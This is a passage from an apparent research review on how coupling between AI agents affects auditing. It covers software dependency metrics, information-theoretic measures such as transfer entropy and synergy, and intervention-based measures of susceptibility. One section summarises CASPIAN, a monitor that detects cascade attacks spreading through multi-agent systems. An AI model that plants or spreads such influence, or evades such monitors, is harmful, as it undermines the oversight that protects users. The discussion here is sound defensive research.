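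Designers of agent systems often aim for modularity, but rarely for ease of diagnosis. A 2025 review of multi-agent system designs found that modularity was a goal in half of the studies. Analysability, the ease of finding the cause of a fault or assessing the effect of a change, was a goal in about 5%. At most about a tenth of the studies with modularity as a goal could therefore also have had analysability as one.

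### Hidden cores in large programs

The evidence on whether structural measures are worth computing comes from studies of ordinary software. These studies describe how programs are built or predict defects and costs. None measured how hard a program was to audit.

Baldwin and colleagues show why indirect dependence needs its own measure. They compared an early version of the Mozilla web browser with a large commercial program. The two scored similarly on the Chidamber and Kemerer coupling metric, at 5.39 and 4.86. But 33% of Mozilla's files belonged to one cyclic group, a set of files in which each depends on every other, directly or indirectly. The largest such group in the commercial program contained only 3.5% of the files.

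Baldwin and colleagues call the largest cyclic group the Core and sort the remaining files by their relation to it. The Core depends on Shared files, Control files depend on the Core, and Peripheral files have no dependence on the Core in either direction. The sorting uses visibility fan-in and fan-out, which count indirect dependences and the component itself as well as direct dependences. Early Mozilla had 561 Core files and 448 Control files, so a change to any one Core file could affect 1,009 files. Version A has no cyclic group of more than one component, because no component depends on itself through others, while all of version B's components are in the Core.

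A cyclic group makes it harder to assign responsibility because each component in it may have caused the state of any other, and only the record of a particular run can establish which did. An investigator can order components outside such a group so that causes always come before effects.

Of the 1,286 releases of 17 programs, 67% had a Core that was large compared with the program and with its other cyclic groups, and another 25% were borderline. The Core ranged from 1% to 75% of files, with a median of 9%. Larger programs tended to have proportionally smaller Cores. The sample was not random, and Baldwin and colleagues do not claim the proportions hold for software in general.

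Their more useful finding for an auditor is that Cores are hard to see. No summary statistic they tried, such as the number of files or the average number of dependences per file, reliably revealed whether a program had a large Core, and neither did the arrangement of files into directories. In one version of Linux, the open-source operating system, the 118 Core files were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories, so someone reviewing one directory at a time would have seen only pieces of the Core. An organization chart of AI agents could also fail to show a Core if agents in different departments depend on one another's output.

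Engineers can change this structure. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared Linux with the first version of Mozilla and found Linux more modular. Mozilla's developers redesigned it to make it easier for outside contributors to work on, and the new version was more modular than Linux. According to Baldwin and colleagues, the redesign of December 1998 cut the Core from 680 files to 223, or from 29% of the program to 15%. Mozilla suggests that a program's purpose does not fix its structure in advance. If it did, a structural indicator would be of little practical use.

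The 2012 study tested more systematically whether loosely organized groups of developers produce loosely coupled programs. MacCormack and colleagues matched open-source programs with programs that had the same function and, where possible, a similar size, but came from commercial firms or other small, close-knit teams. They used a tool to extract the function calls between source files, and from these calculated each program's density of direct dependences and propagation cost.

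| Program type | Open source: direct density | Open source: propagation cost | Close-knit team: direct density | Close-knit team: propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 1.4% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 0.5% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 1.6% | 23.6% | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 0.6% | 7.2% | 0.7% | 24.8% |
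| Database | 0.9% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison. In the spreadsheet pair, it had more direct dependences for its size but less than half the propagation cost. MacCormack and colleagues conclude that the pattern of dependences matters more than their number. Counting the channels between agents could therefore give the wrong answer about which of two systems lets an error travel further.

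The sample is small, and for some products the researchers used the first open release of a formerly commercial program in place of code they could not obtain. The study also measures only structure, so it does not show that the programs with lower propagation cost had fewer faults or that anyone found them easier to understand.

### Coupling, defects and cost

Sturtevant (2013), in *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, studied eight releases of a successful software firm's product. He classified the files in each release as Core, Control, Shared (which he calls "utility") or Peripheral, and compared these classes with the firm's records of bug fixes, output and staff. Each release had between about 10,000 and 14,000 C++ files, which gave him 94,364 observations, each of one file in one release.

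A Core file needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as an otherwise typical Peripheral file. Control files needed 2.4 times as many, and utility files about 1.5 times as many. These comparisons hold constant the file's length, its age, the number of other changes made to it and its cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many separate paths run through the code. The result held when Sturtevant added direct fan-in and fan-out to the model, so a file's position in the whole network of dependencies predicted bug fixes even after accounting for its immediate connections.

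Developers who worked in the Core also produced less. For a typical mix of new features and repairs, the model predicts 5,359 lines of code per release for a developer who works only outside the Core and 3,594 for one who works only inside it, a drop of a third. For pure feature work or pure repair, the drop is a little under half. The uncertainty ranges around these predictions are wide and overlap heavily. Staff turnover showed the largest contrast. The predicted chance of leaving was 2% outside the Core and 31% inside it, but only 17 of the 108 developers in that analysis left.

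This is the best evidence in the software record that a measure of indirect coupling tracks real costs, but it comes from one firm. Sturtevant did not assign developers at random, so those who worked in the Core may have differed from the rest in ways the model omits. The count of bug fixes also depends on someone noticing the bug, which is more likely when half the program relies on the faulty file. For an audit, the productivity result may be more relevant. If developers slow down in the Core because they have to understand more of the program before they can change anything, an auditor might slow down for the same reason, but Sturtevant measured the lines developers wrote, not the time they spent understanding the program.

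### The dispute over size

Sturtevant's decision to hold file length constant bears on an old argument. Large components tend to have more connections and more faults than small ones, so a coupling metric could appear to predict faults when it only measures size indirectly.

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel tested this suspicion in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999), a report that became a journal article in 2001. Earlier results for CBO were mixed. It had predicted faults in an industrial communications system and in student programs, but not in several other systems, and almost none of the earlier studies had accounted for size.

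The test used 174 classes from a C++ telecommunications framework. For each metric, El Emam and colleagues fitted two models to predict whether a class had a fault that caused a failure in use. The first used only the metric, and the second added the number of lines of code. In the first model, a rise of one standard deviation in CBO multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.39. In the second, the multiplier was 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The effects of the other three metrics that had clearly predicted faults alone also disappeared when size was included.

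El Emam and colleagues argued that studies which ignore size overstate the effect of coupling metrics, and that a simple count of lines might predict defects just as well. They did not conclude that the metrics are worthless. When they reanalysed another group's data on 32 classes and allowed for size, several counts taken from early designs, such as how often a class reads or writes data, still predicted defects.

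Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to correcting for class size. A confounding variable has to come causally before the variable whose effect it distorts. Many object-oriented metrics can be computed from a design before the code is written, and size can be measured no earlier than these metrics. Evanco argued that size therefore fails the condition, and that adding it to a model of defects can make the model internally inconsistent.

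The disagreement matters because whether to hold size constant depends on which causal story is right. A class may be long because it does a lot of work, which also brings it into contact with many other classes. Size (or the workload behind it) then produces both the coupling and the faults, and a researcher should hold it constant. But a class may instead be long because it has to handle replies, errors and special cases from the many classes it deals with. Coupling then produces the size, and holding size constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The same problem arises with agents, because a long task may be either the cause or the result of exchanging many messages.

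Whether size causes coupling or the reverse matters less to someone who only wants a warning sign. If the number of lines predicts faults as well as CBO does, both work equally well as warnings, and lines are easier to count. For this purpose, a coupling metric has to improve on predictions based on size.

In one system, coupling did predict faults after accounting for size. *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) examined 24 metrics on the 85 classes of a different telecommunications system, also in C++, in which 31 classes had faults that users had encountered. Most of the metrics again failed to predict faults once size was in the model, and the few that succeeded all measured coupling. Two of these, CBO and a narrower metric called ACMIC, were useful for prediction. ACMIC counts the cases where a method takes an input whose type is a class that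 the method's own class inherits from. In a model that included CBO, ACMIC and the number of lines, the two coupling metrics mattered and the number of lines did not. Given one faulty class and one faultless class, the model assigned the higher risk to the faulty one about 81% of the time.

With size held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in CBO multiplied the odds of a fault by 5.5 in this system, compared with 1.02 in the first. The language, the industry and the method of analysis were the same. El Emam and colleagues note that CBO was the metric least affected by size in the first study, which makes the difference somewhat less puzzling but does not explain it. A coupling threshold that worked for one company's agents might be useless for another's, and nobody could tell in advance from the metric's definition.

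In *Does class size matter?* (2021), Tahir, Bennin and colleagues returned to the question with 23 systems and seven metrics. They tested whether class size mediates or moderates a metric's effect on defects. Size mediates the effect if the metric affects size, which in turn affects defects. Size moderates the effect if the metric's relationship with defects is stronger or weaker in large classes than in small ones. They used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, to judge whether an apparent mediation could be due to chance.

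Size consistently mediated the relationship with defects for only one metric, CBO, and did so in most of the systems. Size also appeared to moderate the relationship between fan-out and defects. For the remaining metrics, its role varied from system to system, and Tahir and colleagues advise researchers to check the role of size in their own data instead of relying on a general rule.

Their result confirms that size and CBO are correlated, but it can't settle the disagreement between El Emam and Evanco. A mediator and a confounder produce the same pattern of correlations in data collected at one time. To tell which role size plays, a researcher needs to know whether size or coupling came first, or to change one and measure the other. This is difficult with finished programs but should be easier with AI agents, because an experimenter can add or remove a channel while keeping the number of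 agents and the task the same. Either way, a new study of coupling and auditability would have to account for size.

### From faults to the work of finding them

In the theory behind these metrics, as El Emam and colleagues describe it, a component's structure affects its cognitive complexity, meaning the mental burden on the people who deal with it, including testers and inspectors. That burden then leads to faults and costly maintenance. Cognitive complexity bears more directly on auditing than structure or faults do, because an auditor would carry much the same burden, but the studies of CBO measure only structure and faults. A metric could predict faults for some reason unrelated to understanding, or fail to predict them in code that is hard to understand but that careful programmers have tested well.

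A few older studies that El Emam and colleagues review looked at the middle step. One compared two systems built by the same staff, one in C and one in C++ with an object-oriented design. The developers found faults much harder to trace in the C++ system because a failure could appear far from the fault that caused it. Each correction also took more than twice as long. An investigator of a failed AI pipeline would face a similar problem. However, the two systems differed in language and design style as well as in how their parts were connected, and the study did not relate tracing time to a coupling metric.

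Another set of experiments timed programmers as they changed equivalent programs with different depths of class inheritance. Deeper inheritance did not always slow them down. In one task, the program with five levels took no longer to change than the program with none, but the program with three levels did. The number of methods a programmer had to trace to make the change predicted the time much better than depth did, and that number depends on the task as well as the program. If auditing works the same way, a question involving two agents in a densely connected system could be quicker to answer than one involving twenty agents in a sparse system, whereas a single coupling figure for the whole system would predict the opposite.

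## Dependence counted from behaviour: information-theoretic measures

A dependence graph can show that the writer receives the retriever's documents, but not whether the drafts change when the documents do. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, provides ways to estimate this from recorded runs.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it:

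H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, the sum runs over all possible values, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that disappear when an observer learns another:

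I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. Suppose the retriever in the letter-answering system fetches outdated warranty terms for half of all letters. Customers receive the wrong decision on 90% of those letters and on 10% of the rest. Half of all decisions are then wrong, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. An auditor who knows which terms the retriever fetched has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

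Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent, so it detects any kind of relationship, including those that ordinary correlation can miss because they don't follow a rising or falling line. However, both measures detect dependence only when the quantities vary. If the planner sent the same query for every letter, the retriever might depend completely on that query, but the mutual information between planner and retriever would be zero.

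The measure also has no direction, so the decision carries the same 0.53 bits about the terms as the terms carry about the decision. Two components can share information because a third influences both or because they run on the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), a study of 18 language models, uses the mutual information between two models' failures on the same tasks as one of its baseline measures. These failures can be dependent even if the models exchange no messages.

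### Total correlation

Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of components:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation measures how much less uncertain the whole system is than it would be if its components were independent. It is appealing as a single coupling score, but *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) objects that it does not show how the dependence is distributed among the components.

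Suppose four agents each vote yes or no with equal probability. In one team, three agents always vote alike and the fourth votes independently. In another, the agents form two independent pairs, and the members of each pair always vote alike. The total correlation is 2 bits in both teams, although an auditor would group the agents differently in each.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy adds a direction by using the order of events. It measures how much the past of X improves a prediction of Y's present, beyond what Y's own past already provides:

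T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ ; X's past | Y's past)

The vertical bar means "given". The transfer entropy from checker to planner is positive if the checker's earlier notes and the planner's earlier plans together predict the planner's next plan better than the planner's earlier plans alone.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain why transfer entropy is an unreliable guide to what influenced what. In a chain where X affects Z and Z affects Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is positive even though X has no direct effect on Y. Analysts can correct for this by also conditioning on the past of Z. The resulting measure, conditional transfer entropy, is zero for this chain.

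Dependence is harder to measure when two components act jointly. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose X and Y produce random bits, and each new value of Z is the exclusive-or of their previous values. The transfer entropy from X to Z and from Y to Z is zero, although X and Y together determine Z completely. An auditor who drew an arrow wherever transfer entropy was positive would therefore draw none. Conditional transfer entropy overcounts in this case, because it assigns 1 bit each to X and Y when Z has only 1 bit of entropy.

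The reason is that transfer entropy adds together two kinds of information, as *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) had already shown. One kind comes from the source alone, and the other is available only by combining the source with the target's own past.

### Synergy and redundancy

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced, separates these kinds. For two sources and an outcome Y, it divides the information into four parts:

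I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Redundancy is the information about an outcome Y that each of two sources, X₁ and X₂, carries by itself. Unique information is available from only one source, and synergy requires both. The information X₁ alone carries about Y is therefore the redundancy plus the information unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it, which convey the message only together. Two copies of an unencrypted letter convey it redundantly.

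Suppose a booking agent writes dates that a billing agent reads. On each run, each agent independently uses day-first or month-first order with equal probability, and the run fails if they differ. Failure is the exclusive-or of their choices. Whichever order one agent uses, the run fails half the time, so either agent's choice alone carries 0 bits of information about failure, but the two choices together carry 1 bit. An auditor who studied only one agent would learn nothing about the cause, even from thousands of runs.

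Suppose both agents hold the same random bit, such as a flag for whether a warranty is valid, and the outcome equals that bit. Either agent's record is then enough to explain the outcome.

| Quantity, in bits | Outcome is the exclusive-or | Outcome copies the shared bit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between the two agents | 0 | 1 |
| Information one agent carries about the outcome | 0 | 1 |
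| Information the pair carries about the outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Total correlation of both agents and the outcome | 1 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0 |

Total correlation is higher in the system that is easier to check agent by agent. Strong dependence can therefore hinder an auditor if it is synergy and help if it is redundancy. An indicator that adds the two may rank systems in the wrong order.

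Both examples are extreme cases. If each agent departed from the agreed date order in only one run in ten, 18% of runs would fail, and each agent's choice alone would provide 0.21 of the 0.68 bits of information about failure that the two choices provide together. Examining agents singly would then help, because a run in which one departed from the order would usually fail. Redundancy also has a drawback, because if the shared flag is wrong, an auditor can tell from either record what happened, but not which agent's copy the outcome relied on.

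### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the decomposition to teams of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to react differently without agreeing on roles.

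Riedl ran 200 teams in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received the rules, a persona and an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". The structure is the same in all three, because every guess affects the total and every agent receives feedback about the total. Propagation cost would therefore be 1.00 in each condition, so it could not detect any difference that the prompts made.

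To calculate information from the guesses, Riedl converted each one to its deviation from an equal share of the target and sorted the deviations into two bins. The main test measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting the pair's next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. A group-level test compares how well the team's total error predicts its own next value with the sum of how well each agent predicts that value. A third test measures how well three agents together predict the next error, and whether they predict it better than the best two of them. Short games inflate such estimates, so Riedl added half a count to every cell of the frequency tables and compared the results with those from shuffled data.

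Pairwise synergy was above its baseline in all three conditions. The group-level test was also positive when Riedl pooled the games, but only about 3.5% of individual games were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The method is therefore much better at describing a population of teams than at diagnosing a single team, which is what an auditor usually has to investigate.

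The instruction to consider other agents had the clearest effect. Groups of three predicted the next error better than chance only in that condition, and even there the best pair accounted for nearly all of their predictive power. Agents settled into more distinct roles when they had personas, and the roles were most distinct when they also had the instruction. The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but teams with more of both did better. Three of the four other models that Riedl tested behaved similarly, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

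Riedl acknowledges that the study covers one task and that some of its measures are limited to pairs, so they miss synergy among larger groups. This could be a serious gap in an audit. For example, three agents might each choose a date order at random, with the run failing whenever an odd number of them choose month-first. No single choice or pair of choices would then carry any information about failure, but all three together would carry 1 bit.

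### Synergy inside a language model

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy between parts of a single model. In most of the models studied, the parts were attention heads, which select the earlier text that the model draws on at each step. In one model, they were experts, sub-networks of which only some are active for each token.

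The models answered prompts on subjects from grammar to emotional understanding, with 100 tokens per answer. At each token, the researchers reduced a head's output to one number, its overall magnitude. They calculated synergy and redundancy over time for every pair of heads and ranked each head by the balance between them. Heads in the middle layers had mainly synergistic relations, while those in the early and late layers had mainly redundant ones. In saved copies of one model from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually.

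Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then removed units, and the model's next-token predictions changed more when they removed the most synergistic units first than when they removed units in random order. They also added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the units. This reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random units did, and adding noise to redundant units had the smallest effect. Training only the more synergistic half of one model's heads by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, improved its mathematics more than training the redundant half or a random half. They found no such difference when training on worked examples.

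The removal tests are good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on these units. They are weaker evidence that synergy is the reason. The synergistic units cluster in the middle layers and the random ones come from the whole model, so position in the network could explain part of the difference. The study also did not test whether people could explain or audit the units. But if the synergy estimates are right, a researcher who describes middle-layer heads one at a time will miss information that the heads carry only in combination.

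### The case for a common definition

Researchers often call a system's behaviour "emergent" when they cannot trace it to the system's parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. For example, "synergy" may refer to interaction between attention heads, a team's advantage over independent agents, or the benefit a person gets from working with AI. The paper proposes that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task.

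An information-theoretic measure would make a claim of emergence testable, because whoever makes the claim has to name the parts, the outcome, the time lag and the definition of redundancy. An auditor could choose rule violations during a run as the outcome. Synergy about that outcome would mean that separate checks of the components could not fully explain the violations, which synergy about the team's task performance would not imply.

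Riedl and Rosas connect synergy with fragility and redundancy with robustness, because synergistic information disappears if one source is missing. The same applies to audit records. If the booking agent's log is lost, an auditor can't learn anything from the billing agent's log about why a run failed, but can still recover the warranty flag from one surviving copy.

Riedl and Rosas do not insist on a full calculation. In a study of people who answered questions with an AI's help, they try to establish synergy by ruling out the other three parts. For example, they conclude that the AI's unique information cannot explain people's improvement, because people also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. This inference is doubtful. If the analyst records the AI's contribution only as right or wrong, the record is "wrong" for every one of these questions, and a constant cannot contribute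 synergy either. If the analyst instead records everything the AI wrote, that text could be informative even though the AI could not solve the question alone.

Riedl and Rosas accept the use of simpler measures but argue that these are not enough on their own, because they mix synergy with redundancy and researchers need the decomposition to interpret them. The group-level test in the guessing game, for example, subtracts each agent's information separately. It therefore subtracts shared information many times, and the result can be negative even when synergy is present.

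Another objection is that attention heads, agent teams and people working with AI have too little in common for one theory. Riedl and Rosas treat this as an empirical question and offer five conjectures to test it, none of them about oversight. They also acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which in a language model could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer.

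### Turning text into variables

All these formulas require quantities whose probabilities are known or can be estimated. The guessing game supplies numbers, but most agents exchange prose, and an exact message may never occur twice. An analyst can reduce each message to a category, such as "approves" or "refuses", but the result then omits any influence that the categories don't capture.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) avoids categories by using a language model to estimate the probabilities. The model calculates how likely a speaker's message is, first with the whole conversation available and then with another speaker's earlier messages hidden. The average difference, in bits per token, is a form of transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, it averaged 1.70 from persuader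 to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. An auditor of version B could use the same method to estimate how much the checker's notes help predict the planner's plans.

The values depend on which model estimates them, so Goodall and colleagues recommend using the same one throughout a study. Their main findings held with three different models. A hidden common influence, such as a shared topic, can still raise the values.

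A message can have a substantial effect even when the measure is low. The measure fell when persuaders told personal stories. Goodall and colleagues attribute this to content that was of little help in predicting the listener's next words, and they caution that the stories may still have been persuasive. The measure reflects how predictable the words are, but an auditor cares about their consequences, which can be reversed by adding a single "not".

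### Few runs, rival definitions and growing cost

Mutual information estimated from few runs is usually too high. Suppose two agents each choose independently and at random among ten options. Their true mutual information is zero, but if an analyst records 50 runs and treats the observed frequencies as probabilities, the estimate will average about 1.2 bits. With 5,000 runs, the average falls to about 0.01 bits. An auditor with only a few traces could therefore mistake independent agents for tightly coupled ones.

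Comparing the result with one from shuffled data helps separate real dependence from bias, because shuffling breaks real connections but leaves much of the bias in place. The shuffled data must otherwise resemble the original. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such comparisons become unreliable when behaviour changes over time, as it does while agents are learning.

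Standard information theory gives three equations for the four parts of the decomposition, so researchers have to add a definition of one part, such as redundancy. More data cannot settle which definition to use. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and find no consensus.

The choice of redundancy measure can change the result considerably. Suppose a run ends in one of three equally common ways: the retriever raises an alarm, the checker raises an alarm, or neither does. The two alarm records together carry 1.58 bits about the ending. Williams and Beer take the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each possible ending, and average these amounts. This gives 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 of synergy. A popular alternative, minimum mutual information, averages each source's information over the endings first, then takes the smaller average. This gives 0.92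 bits of redundancy and 0.67 of synergy, which is twice the synergy found with Williams and Beer's measure.

Both definitions also yield synergy where many researchers would expect none. If two agents ignore each other and each repeats its own last random bit, both definitions assign 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy to the pair's next move. Riedl's pairwise test uses these two definitions with the same arrangement of sources and outcome. One of its shuffles preserves each agent's pattern over time but breaks the alignment between agents, so much of this artefact should appear in that baseline too. Without such a baseline, an auditor could not take the raw figure as evidence that the agents interact.

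*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no definition of redundancy can satisfy Williams and Beer's basic requirements, keep every part of the decomposition non-negative, and equal the sources' mutual information when the outcome is a copy of the sources. Published accounts can also disagree about which definition a study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's definition in their methods, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same work as using minimum mutual information. Riedl and Rosas advise choosing a definition that suits the data and the question, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other definitions.

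The full decomposition also quickly becomes too large to manage, with 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. Version A's five components give 7,579 parts, and counting version B's notepad as a sixth source raises the number to 7,828,352. Researchers therefore analyse only pairs or triples, or calculate a single figure for the balance between synergy and redundancy. A team of ten agents has only 45 pairs, but analysing pairs misses failures that depend on three agents at once. A balance near zero can mean that a system has either little of both or a lot of both.

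### Use in audits

No study appears to have tested whether any of these measures predicts how well auditors do. The closest work, *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), uses transfer entropy as an auditor's tool. It presents a program that monitors for cascade attacks, in which harmful influence enters through one agent and spreads to others. After each turn, the program estimates conditional transfer entropy between agents through messages, shared memory, tools and execution. It raises an alarm when influence grows and spreads in a characteristic way, and identifies the agent with the strongest outgoing influence at that point as the origin.

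The tests covered 2,908 traces from four agent frameworks. On AutoGen, the program detected 86.8% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 71.3% for a language model that read the full trace. In one set of AutoGen attacks, it identified the correct origin 86.0% of the time. These results suggest that measured influence can help locate the origin of a planted attack. They do not show that systems with more influence between agents are harder to audit. Strong influence from one agent might even make the origin easier to find.

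The only hint about structure is that every detection method in the comparison did worse on a debate framework than on AutoGen. Venkatesh and colleagues think this is probably because influence is more distributed in the debates. But the two frameworks differ in other ways too, and the study did not vary coupling alone.

Mutual information can also help grade the auditor. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy to distinguish an auditor that makes random mistakes from one that gives nearly the same answer every time. If the writer causes 80% of failures, an auditor that always blames the writer is right 80% of the time, but the mutual information between its answers and the true cause is 0 bits.

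## Influence measured by intervention, and forecasts from network shape

Information-theoretic measures rely on recorded runs, where two outputs may vary together only because of a common cause. Someone who can rerun the system can rule this out by changing one component's output, letting the others continue, and comparing the result with an unchanged run.

Intervention also reveals dependence that mutual information misses. In the earlier example, where two agents choose date orders at random, neither choice alone carries any information about failure. But if an investigator reverses the booking agent's choice and holds the billing agent's fixed, the outcome changes every time. Half of these changes turn success into failure and half do the opposite, so the average failure rate stays the same and the investigator has to count how often the outcome changes. Altering the planner's query can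 likewise reveal a dependence that is hidden when the query never varies.

The method has problems. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when nobody has changed anything, and the investigator needs several unchanged runs for comparison. The investigator's change may also be unlike the mistakes the component really makes. For example, a writing model that ignores a page of nonsense might still rely on warranty terms that expired last month.

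### Two kinds of susceptibility

Susceptibility is how much an output changes when someone deliberately changes another component's output by one unit. Prose has no natural unit, so in *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how strongly agents endorse values such as equality or national security. They took 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychology questionnaire, and used language models to write ten yes-or-no questions about each. Another model scored the agents' answers from 0 (complete rejection of the value) to 10 (complete endorsement). On a sample of 224 answers, its scores differed from human scores by about 0.8 points on average.

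To measure the susceptibility of a single agent, the researchers show it five other agents' answers before it gives its own. They prompt some of the five to take an extreme position, vary the strength of this push, and fit a straight line to the results:

agent's score = β × average score of the answers it read + constant

The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.56 and the other agents' average rises by two points, the agent's own score rises by about 1.1.

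| Model | Average β over 56 values |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the spread between them is more informative than the individual figures. Two systems with the same dependence graph would have the same propagation cost, but agents in one could influence one another almost twice as much as agents in the other just because the systems run on different models.

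The slope also varies within a single model. Qwen3-8B had a slope of 1.05 on preserving one's public image, but averaged 0.42 on the group of values that includes equality and social justice. Its slopes were also higher when the five answers came from more varied perspectives, even though the answers' average score was about the same. In a control experiment, the other agents spoke with great confidence but did not promote the value in question. The agent's score moved by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when they did promote it, so part of the measured influence is a response to tone. An auditor of the letter-answering system would have to measure susceptibility on refunds and warranty terms, because a slope for equality would be a poor guide.

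Liu and colleagues define a separate measure for the whole system. They push one agent towards an extreme score and record how far the final outputs move:

system susceptibility = average over outputs of |score with the push − score without it| ÷ intended change at the source

Suppose the researchers try to move the planner six points, from 4 to 10. If one final output moves by 1.2 points and another does not move at all, the average movement is 0.6, so the system susceptibility is 0.10. The figure for the output that moved is 0.20. These numbers are typical of the 60 tests, in which system susceptibility averaged 0.10 and the figure for the most affected output averaged 0.20, exceeding 0.3 in a quarter of the tests. Part of this gap is expected, because the largest of several numbers can't be smaller than their average and random variation widens the difference. Still, an auditor who looked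 only at the average could miss the output that changed most.

The two measures are related. The researchers pushed every agent in the first layer of a network with five agents per layer. The effect persisted through later layers for a value with a slope of 0.98, but faded within the first few layers for a value with a slope of 0.28.

### A forecast from the graph

Measuring system susceptibility takes many runs, so it would be convenient to predict it from the graph. Liu and colleagues tested a simple formula:

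forecast = β × share of outputs the component can reach ÷ (1 + number of incoming arrows)

Version A has one final output, the mailed reply, and every component can reach it. The table below uses a slope of 0.56 and also shows an alternative calculation in which each component passes on 56% of the average change in its inputs.

| Changed component | Incoming arrows | Forecast | Effect on the mailed reply if influence fades at each step |
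|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Retriever | 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Writer | 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Checker | 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Sender | 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The forecast ranks the planner as the most influential component and the writer as the least. The alternative ranks the writer well above the planner because the writer is closer to the output. The forecast's formula ignores distance to the output and divides by the number of arrows coming into an agent. It divides because the researchers intervene by adding slanted messages to what an agent reads, and an agent with other inputs gives those messages less weight. The writer's low forecast therefore applies to attempts to mislead the writer from outside. If the writer itself invents a warranty condition, its other inputs do not dilute the mistake in the draft.

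One experiment suggests that influence need not fade with distance. The researchers built a pipeline in which a planner outlines an opinion piece, a drafter writes it and a reviser polishes it. They told only the planner to hold one of two values strongly. A separate model then rated each text's endorsement of that value from 1 to 7. Without the instruction, the ratings were 3 or 4 at every stage. With it, the outline averaged 7.0 and the final piece averaged 6.9 for one value and 7.0 for the other. The drafter may pass along the outline's slant because its job is to carry out the outline. However, both values had high slopes, and a scale that stops at 7 can hide some loss.

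*ValueFlow* treats each call to an agent as a separate point, so the graph has no loops. If each call in version B could affect the reply and read notes from all four other components, the forecast for version B would be 0.56 ÷ 5, or 0.11. By this formula, the notepad unexpectedly makes the system less sensitive to a push on any one component, even though it raises propagation cost to the maximum. Both figures could be right, because adding inputs can create more routes for an error while weakening each route.

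Liu and colleagues compared the forecast with measured system susceptibility in 144 cells, each a combination of a value, a topology and the place where they made the change. The correlation was 0.34, so the forecast explained about 12% of the variation. The correlation was much higher in a mesh (0.67), where agents exchange messages directly with many others, and in a chain (0.52). In a star, it was −0.23, so components with higher forecasts tended to have slightly smaller effects.

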